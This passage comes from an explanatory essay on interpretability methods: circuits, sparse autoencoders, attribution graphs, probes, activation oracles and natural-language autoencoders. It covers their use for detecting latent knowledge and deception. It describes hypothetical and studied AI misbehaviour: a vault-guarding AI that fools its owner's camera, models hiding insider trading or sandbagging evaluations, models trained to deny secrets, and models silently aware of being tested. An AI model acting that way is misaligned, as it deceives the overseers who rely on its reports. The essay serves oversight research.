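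The description also let Nanda and colleagues show that the network was building the general method long before its test accuracy jumped. They removed the five frequencies from the output at different stages of training and measured the effect on the memorised pairs. The damage grew steadily from about 1,400 passes to 9,400, while the scores on new pairs stayed poor. Test accuracy jumped when training removed what was left of the memorised solution.

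Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures work only for small networks on this kind of task. The task also made the analysis easier, because waves are a natural way to describe addition on a circle. Multiplication modulo a prime had looked much messier, because the networks seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of waves. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵, their product is 3⁸, which equals 3² = 2, because the powers repeat after six steps. Multiplying therefore amounts to adding exponents. When the researchers analysed a network in terms of these exponents, they found that it used a few clean frequencies.

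This is encouraging, because an earlier failure came from the analysis, not the network. But it also means that researchers who don't know the right mathematics may wrongly conclude that a network has no readable algorithm. For most of what a language model does, nobody has a theory like the one mathematicians have for multiplication.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, handles a piece of ordinary language. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". On prompts like this, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's raw score was higher by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes it about 35 times as likely as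 the wrong one.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced what one head sent to a chosen later part with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the lead fell, that connection mattered. They found 26 heads, which carry out three main steps:

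1. Some heads notice that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer attention away from "John".
3. The "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Tests on individual heads supported these roles. When Wang and colleagues gave the name movers' weights a single name to copy, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

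They then tested the circuit as a whole by replacing the activation of each head outside it with that head's average over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the lead, which is its faithfulness score. A smaller circuit that left out several kinds of head scored about the same, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

The missing heads were hard to find because some work only when others fail. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, since other heads took over the copying. They included eight of these backup heads in the circuit. To look for further gaps, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results:

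```
incompleteness = | lead of circuit without K  −  lead of full model without K |
```

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should affect both equally. The effects were nearly equal when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But when an algorithm searched for the set that produced the largest gap, the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original lead. So the circuit description fails for some interventions on the heads it names.

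It also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues did not work out what these layers contribute, or why the heads in the second step attend where they do.

The circuit was more useful for predicting mistakes. If the model finds the right name by avoiding the one that occurs twice, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues therefore added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. Adding an extra "John" instead had no such effect. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that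 they don't fully understand what happens inside the model when it processes them. But the main idea, that the model detects a repeated name, correctly predicted its behaviour on new inputs.

### Separating overlapping concepts

An attention head may do many unrelated jobs, which is one reason researchers look for smaller units. Single neurons are smaller, but they also often respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by making each concept a direction across many neurons. This works well as long as only a few concepts are active at a time.

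Suppose two neurons represent three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1 | 0 |
| Rivers | 0 | 1 |
| Music | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Neuron 1 responds to both loans and music, so no single label fits it. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three concepts from the activations alone. It turns the activations x into a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

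```
f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec
minimise   ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i
```

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, with its length fixed at 1. If the activations are (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder could rebuild them from 1 unit of music or from 0.6 units of loans plus 0.8 units of rivers. Both are exact, but the penalty is λ for music and 1.4λ for loans and rivers together, so training favours music.

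That is usually a sensible guess, but it is wrong if the text was about a loan for a house by a river. The loss function rewards the shortest explanation that fits, and the model may not divide its concepts that way.

### From features to attribution graphs

A list of features shows what a model represents but not how it gets from one to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, therefore used transcoders. Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations, a transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the layer. In their version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every MLP layer from there on. They trained it with a loss much like the autoencoder's:

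```
minimise   Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)
```

Here y is an MLP layer's real output, ŷ is the prediction, and a_i is a feature's activation. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features.

To explain one output, Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph:

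1. They run the model on a prompt and record its activations and attention patterns.
2. They replace the MLP layers with transcoder features and add an error term wherever the features fall short, so that all activations match the original.
3. They hold the attention patterns fixed, which makes each feature's input a simple sum of contributions from earlier features.
4. They draw an arrow for each contribution, which is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two.
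5. They remove the less important features and arrows. This typically leaves a tenth of the features, while the share of behaviour the graph explains falls by about 20%.
6. They group similar features by hand, then test the resulting story by changing those features in the original model.

For the loan network, the refused applicant's graph would have an arrow from h1 to the score with a value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and an arrow from h2 to the score with a value of 0.5 × (−4) = −2. These values add up to her score of −1.5.

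A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it could have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not lead to Sacramento.

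They also found that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and changing them there changed the word at the end of the next line. They found such features in about half the poems they examined.

### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so the figure doesn't show how often the explanations were right. They also call their published examples a biased sample and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

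Without the error terms, the transcoder version of an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts, after Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident. The features reconstructed the MLP outputs with a normalised error of about 11.5% in that model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the error terms the match is perfect, but only because they contain whatever the features missed. In one attempted jailbreak with scrambled spelling, nearly everything in the graph above the scrambled words was error, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

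Because attention is held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to one part of the text rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces "Sally" to the earlier mention but doesn't show how the model located it, which is the interesting part and what earlier work on induction heads had explained. For a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model copied the letter of the right option but not how it identified that option.

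A transcoder can also produce the right activations by a different route from the original model. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Their tests of individual stories were also fairly lenient, because they usually changed whole groups of features and used the layer where the change had the most effect. The way they set up the intervention forced some effects inside the model to match the graph, so changes to the model's answer, such as a switch to "Sacramento", are better evidence.

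### Explanations that fail on other data

To name a feature, researchers usually read the texts that activate it most and look for a pattern. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easily this can go wrong. This is the BERT result that the AI Frontiers essay used as evidence. One neuron in the last layer, number 221, seemed to have a different meaning in each collection of text:

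| Source of the sentences | What the most activating sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They asked about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | They began with a date and described an event |
| Novels | Someone took out or picked up an object |

Each pattern looks convincing if you see only one collection. To find out how common such patterns were, two people looked for them in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had activated anything strongly. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. They also both found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which nobody had any reason to think the model used. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

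Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens because BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the model's activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction will then tend to come from the same cluster and have something in common, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent anything. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

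This objection applies to the conditions for recovery because someone who names a neuron based on one dataset hasn't yet tested the name on new inputs. It matters less for modular addition, where Nanda and colleagues could check every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues reduce the problem by using several text collections and by showing texts that activate a feature weakly as well as strongly, but they say their labels are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. They also had trouble finding general features. Across twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", no single feature was active every time.

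### Chosen tasks and manual work

Another objection is that researchers choose tasks they expect to be able to explain. Wang and colleagues picked theirs partly because a simple algorithm solves it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of GPT-2 small, reused the task because "it has the right shape for what we wanted to do". Choosing tasks this way is reasonable when developing a method, but success on them doesn't show how often the method would work on a behaviour someone urgently needed to understand.

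The way Claude 3.5 Haiku does ordinary addition suggests that the algorithms behind many behaviours will be harder to recover. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found features that estimate the size of the answer and others that act as a lookup table for the last digit, so that 6 and 9 give a 5, and together these produce 95. They describe this as several rules of thumb working together, with no single coherent program. An accurate description of such a system could be long even for a simple task, which supports the AI Frontiers argument that usable explanations of large models must leave things out. Still, people can follow the description of how the model adds these two numbers, so the lack of one neat algorithm doesn't make recovery impossible.

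The work also takes a lot of time. Nanda and colleagues needed considerable manual effort for a one-layer network, and Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping of features labour-intensive. Even the small circuits in weight-sparse transformers took about a day each.

One reply is that software can do more of this work. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools that build attribution graphs for popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Outside researchers can use them to make their own graphs, but someone still has to interpret the results. Investigator agents with access to a model's internals could do some of that interpretation.

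But such agents are hard to test. If an agent is asked to recover a circuit that people have already worked out, the language model may have read about it, so a fair test needs circuits that nobody has published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit in detail, down to the numbers of particular heads, and refers to published work on it. GPT-5 also credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

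The methods now work on a wider range of systems, which is a better reply to the charge of choosing easy cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a model that does modular addition with images. That is still a toy task. The strongest recent results on large commercial models come from a different approach, in which researchers look for the intermediate steps of a computation without trying to map the whole circuit.

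### Intermediate steps as words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It translates a model's activations into a list of words that they make the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues computed how a small change in its activations affects the final layer, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

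```
J       = average of ∂h_final / ∂h
lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))
```

Here h is the activation at one layer, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. Averaging keeps the effects that hold across many contexts, since on a single prompt an activation might affect a word only because of that context.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven" in later ones. None of these words appeared in the output. A black-box test could have obtained the answer by asking for it, but could not have observed the intermediate 9 while the model was copying the sentence.

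They also tested whether these representations cause the model's answers. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the J-lens direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Across many categories, these swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words. A comparison between two parts of the same concept is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations that represent a concept and divided them into the part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce and the part that was left over. Typically, the J-lens part was only 6–7% of the total, measured by variance. They then scaled both parts to the same size and repeated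 the swaps:

| What they swapped | New item among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions alone | 88% |
| The part of the concept that J-lens directions reproduce | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

Even the remaining 5% disappeared when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-lens directions in later layers. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore seems to have little influence on whether the model can name it. They also report that when these directions are suppressed, the model can still write fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning, which suggests the directions do more than prepare words.

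Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the method. The method has clear limits as a way of recovering algorithms. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable. Sparse combinations of J-lens directions account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations. The lens shows that the model went from nine to seven, but it doesn't identify the heads and neurons that subtracted the two.

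## Whether inner methods find knowledge that a model does not show

The Jacobian lens detected a 9 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote, but the model would probably have given the number if asked. Latent knowledge is harder to find, because the model gives no sign of having it and may even deny it.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrate this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which the owner watches through a camera. Suppose the system lets a thief take the diamond and then puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The owner still sees a diamond and has no reason to complain. But because the system arranged the trick, something inside it presumably represents that the diamond is gone.

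The owner could train the system to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" by rewarding the answers she believes are right. The system could earn this reward by reporting what it knows, or by reporting what she would conclude from the camera. These answers differ only when the camera misleads her. She labels those cases wrongly, so training on them would favour telling her what she believes.

The vault illustrates all three difficulties that Räuker and colleagues raise. The system's behaviour does not reveal the theft, the system may have no concept that matches "the diamond is in the vault", and its internal model of vaults may be too advanced for people to interpret. Räuker and colleagues name probing as a method that has shown potential.

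### How a probe works

To train a probe for truth, a researcher would go through these steps:

1. She collects statements and labels each one true or false.
2. She runs the model on every statement and records the activations h at one layer, either at a single token (often the last) or averaged over all tokens.
3. She trains a small classifier on these activations and leaves the model itself unchanged.
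4. She tests the classifier on statements that she kept out of its training.

The classifier is usually linear:

```
P(true) = σ(w·h + b)
```

Here w is a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. Researchers often repeat the procedure at every layer with the same kind of probe. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, this shows where the property is easiest to read.

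A probe on the loan network could use h1 and h2 to predict an applicant's postcode. The best possible probe predicts "inside the district" whenever h2 is positive, which is right for six of the eight applicants. It misses the two low-income applicants inside the district because h1 and h2 are both 0 for them, as they are for their neighbours outside.

Suppose the bank repairs the network by changing the weight of −4 to 0. The activations stay the same, so the probe is still right for six applicants out of eight, even though the postcode no longer affects any decision. An auditor who treated the probe's success as proof of bias would wrongly conclude that the repaired network was biased.

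Researchers check for this mistake in two ways. In a control task, they give the examples arbitrary labels and train the probe again. If it learns those labels almost as well as the real ones, its success is weak evidence about the model. They can also change the activations along w to see whether this affects the model's output, since a direction that detects a concept well may do little to control it, as in AxBench.

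Neither check removes the problem with the vault. A probe learns whatever separates the examples labelled true from those labelled false. If the labellers think bats are blind, the probe may learn to detect what people believe instead of what the model represents as true.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each question, they write one text x⁺ that answers "yes" and another text x⁻ that answers "no". They subtract the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word is present. They then train a probe p to minimise this loss, averaged over all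 the questions:

```
L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²
```

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence, because without it the probe could output 0.5 every time.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
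| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Swapping the two probabilities does not change the loss, so the method can sort answers into two groups, but someone then has to work out which group is true.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten question-answering datasets. On average, it was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when a prompt led the model to give wrong answers. *Intention Collapse* (2026), a later paper on reasoning in language models, takes this as evidence that models can "know" without reliably "saying".

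In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues raised the serious objection that properties other than truth can also make the loss small. For example, there are 1,024 ways to divide ten questions between a "yes" group and a "no" group. For each of them, a probe has a loss of exactly 0 if it gives "yes" a probability of 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, and gives "no" the opposite. Only one of these divisions matches the right answers.

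Some of these divisions are easier to find in the activations than others, so training tends to settle on the most prominent feature. When Farquhar and colleagues added "banana" or "shed" at random to the texts, the method often sorted the texts by the added word. When a text mentioned a character's opinion, the probe could detect that opinion instead of the right answer.

Models may have a direction for truth even if the objection is right, but a low loss is not evidence that a probe has found that direction. In the vault example, a probe that tracks what the owner would believe is just as consistent as one that tracks what is true, because she would not believe both a statement and its negation.

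### Models that give wrong answers on cue

One way to test a probe is to build a model that gives wrong answers under known conditions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) introduces 12 datasets and a set of models fine-tuned to make systematic errors if and only if the word "Bob" is in the prompt. The researchers therefore know both the right answer and the wrong one the model was trained to give.

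Simple probes recovered the right answer from the activations even when "Bob" was in the prompt. They also worked on problems harder than those in their training data. This is encouraging for overseeing systems that surpass people, who may be able to label only the easy questions. Mallen and colleagues attribute the success to middle layers that represent the answer the same way in any context.

These models may be easy cases, though. Each was an ordinary language model that a small amount of extra training taught to respond differently to one word. It could easily have kept its original way of working out the answer and changed only the last steps. A model that had learned to mislead people throughout its training might not represent the truth as clearly.

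Researchers have also found knowledge that ordinary models fail to express. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes work by Gekhman and colleagues in which a model's internal scores ranked the correct answer first, but the model consistently failed to give it. In *Intention Collapse*, probes sometimes still predicted correctness better than chance when a multiple-choice format made the model's answers worse. Both results suggest that activations can contain information missing from the answer. But a model that fails to retrieve a fact is not concealing it, and rewording the question might be enough to get the correct answer.

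### Detecting deception when it is rare

Other probes are trained to detect deception itself. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and tested them on situations such as the model hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly in an evaluation. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers did not think this was good enough for a robust defence.

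One reason for caution is that deception may be rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive. For 100,000 replies, the numbers are:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged replies | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |

Only 8.7% of the flagged replies are deceptive. If deception were ten times rarer, the share would fall to about 0.9%. Reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few deceptive replies. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 49% of the flags in the original example would be correct.

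Whether a precision of 8.7% is good enough depends on how the developer uses the flags. A developer who ended every flagged conversation would mostly be interrupting honest replies. But if staff read the flagged replies, the probe saves them a lot of work, because they would find 95 deceptive replies among the 1,094 flagged, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain about one.

The calculation also assumes that the probe works as well in use as it did in tests. Researchers measured the 95% on kinds of deception they had thought of and could label. In the vault, the owner has no labels for the cases that matter most, so she cannot measure how many of them the probe misses.

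### Three kinds of planted secret

Probes answer one question that somebody has chosen in advance. To see which methods can recover more varied secrets, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it:

| Setting | The secret | How the model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold", that the model gives hints about but never says | From training conversations that never contain the word |
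| Secret side constraint | An extra instruction, such as "reply in Polish" | From an encoded message in the prompt |
| User gender | Whether the user is male or female | From training on questions whose answers all suit one gender |

The researchers first checked that the models used their secret knowledge. For instance, a Taboo model free to give hints about any word should consistently choose the one from its training.

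A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. It was given the kind of secret to look for, a conversation and the output of one technique, and had to guess the secret. One inner technique was the logit lens, which translates the activations of a middle layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. Another listed the most informative features from a sparse autoencoder. The black-box techniques included writing the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The second could reveal the secret if training taught only the assistant character to keep it.

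With ordinary questions, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder clearly helped the auditor in most settings. Information from the original models, which had no secrets, did not help except in the encoded-message setting, where the original model could already decode some of the messages. This control shows that the inner techniques detected something about the secret itself.

When prompts demanded the secret, the black-box techniques worked best. Writing the beginning of the reply or of the user's next message led to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The inner techniques also helped there, but less. Almost nothing worked for Taboo, where training had strongly suppressed the secret English word. But the success rate rose notably when Cywiński and colleagues used the black-box techniques and also asked for the word in another language.

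They explain that the inner techniques did worse on these prompts because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so the secret often does not appear in the activations. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of Taboo models, looked for the secret by applying the logit lens at layer 32 while a model was giving hints, when it had to use the word. Their explanation weakens the argument that hidden knowledge must be visible from the inside. The knowledge has to be somewhere in the weights, but a tool that reads activations can find it only when the model uses it.

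The way researchers plant a secret can also make it too easy to find. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models only on data about the secret, which biased the activations towards it everywhere. This made inner techniques look unrealistically effective on Taboo. For the revised version, they also trained the models on ten times as many unrelated examples, which removed much of that advantage.

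The black-box successes have limits too. Commercial interfaces do not always allow these techniques. The models learned their secrets in one short round of training, and Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets learned through long, complex training might be harder for their methods to find. They admit that a person might have discovered these secrets through a longer conversation, so the experiment does not show a clear need for any special technique.

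### Asking questions about activations

The logit lens returns a list of words, which the auditor still has to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. To ask about an application letter, for example, a researcher would:

1. run the bank's model on the letter and record the activations v at some of its tokens;
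2. write a question for the oracle, such as "Is this applicant's address a disadvantage?", with a placeholder for each recorded activation;
3. add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders;
4. read the oracle's answer.

The third step uses a formula that rescales each recorded activation to the same size as the activation h already at the placeholder:

```
h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖
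```

The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will interpret, then trains on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions given to a model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the recorded activations. The last kind needs no human labels. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours on one high-end chip.

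On the secret-keeping models, the oracles did better than the inner techniques of Cywiński and colleagues, and matched or beat the black-box ones in two of the three settings. This was a difficult test because the oracles had not been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

Activations contain a lot of information about the surrounding text, so an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle that only reconstructs the text can score as well as one that reads the model's deeper knowledge.

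To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave the models a sentence containing only a name and asked the oracle about facts that were not in the text, such as the person's favourite food. For the open-weight models, fully trained oracles got about 14% right, compared with 5% for untrained ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, fully trained oracles got about 35% right.

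So the oracles found some information that was only in the weights. But the fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly when researchers asked them directly. These models were not hiding the facts, and in that case asking them worked much better than asking an oracle.

Oracles also give guesses as answers, because they were never trained to express uncertainty. In a separate experiment, Anthropic researchers found that rewording a question could change an oracle's score by 10%. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can also take "Russian" from the question and build a plausible reply around it, whatever the activations contain.

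Another approach is to train the model to report on itself, because models seem to explain their own computations better than other models can. *Split Personality Training* (2026) teaches a model an alternate persona meant to reveal what the model knows. But the persona's report is still a self-explanation, so it needs the same testing for faithfulness as any other.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

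A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average error:

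```
L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,     where z = V(h)

share of variation explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)
```

V is the verbaliser, R is the reconstructor and h̄ is the average activation. A share of 0 means the descriptions are no better than always guessing the average, and a share of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training, while reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that allow a good reconstruction.

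This loss does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries of text that Claude had written. After this first stage, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variation, and further training raised the figure to 60–80%.

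The result was useful during an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, and before anything in the prompt obviously suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. An oracle could have confirmed the idea, but only if someone had thought to ask about Russian.

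### How to check what the descriptions say

The simplest check is to compare a description with the text the model was reading, and many descriptions fail it. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the general theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history might name a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

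This check covers only claims about the model's input text. The claims that matter for latent knowledge are about what the model thinks, and researchers have no text to compare those with, though they can test them indirectly in several ways.

To check whether the verbaliser and the reconstructor share a private code, researchers can paraphrase the description or translate it into French. If the reconstruction depended on hidden signals in the wording, these changes should make it much worse. They made it only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

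Researchers can also edit a description of a model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, a prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, reconstructed the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. A similar edit, replacing a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse", worked about half the time.

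In a third test, researchers make a model more or less likely to believe that it is being evaluated, because they cannot observe this belief directly and the model may not mention it. The descriptions mentioned being tested more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when Claude rewrote the prompts to sound realistic. Steering the model towards or away from the idea that it was being tested also changed how often the descriptions mentioned it, in the expected direction.

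Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted the model as aware of being tested in a conversation if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens indicated it. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 it never mentioned being tested. The measure is crude, because if only one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of conversations would still be counted. In ordinary coding conversations the figure was 4% (2 out of 50), and both of those conversations were about designing evaluations. The measure can also miss a lot of awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own writing did. The measure is therefore better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often a model knows it is being tested.

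### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

An independent experiment casts more doubt on the descriptions. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained an autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, but started it with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false.

| | Started with honest descriptions | Started with false ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims at the start of reinforcement | 21% | 0.08% |
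| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Variation explained at the end | 70% | 68% |

The two versions reconstructed the activations almost equally well, though nearly everything in the second version's descriptions was implausible. A good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true. Reinforcement also made the honest version's descriptions less plausible.

One possible reason is that the false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may carry much of the information the reconstructor needs. False claims may also vary with the text in regular ways the reconstructor can learn. Training did remove useless claims. When the researchers made every initial description end with a call for the destruction of Carthage, that ending soon disappeared.

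The experiment used an old, small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and even its honest version was much less accurate than Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's version explained less of the variation, about 61%, which also suggests that better reconstruction does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

### Predicting what a model would do differently

A description can be true and still fail to explain why a model behaved as it did. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a model's activations helps explain its behaviour. They collected unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted and edited the prompts to look for its causes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

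A second language model then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than with the conversation alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor. The tools changed some of its predictions, but they misled it or left out important information often enough to offset the cases where they helped.

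The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it produced, but not the connection between them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the cause explicitly for only 0.6%. The test allowed the tools only to read activations, so its results don't cover steering or patching, which can test causes directly. It also concerned ordinary mistakes, where the conversation already contains many clues. A model that was concealing something might leave fewer clues in its text.

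## How the families compare when tested on the same models

Most of the experiments so far tested one family at a time, on tasks that suited it. A comparison is fairer if investigators examine the same models for the same flaws and only their tools differ. Researchers usually run such comparisons on model organisms, models they have trained to have a known flaw, so they can check the investigators' answers.

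### A game with a hidden objective

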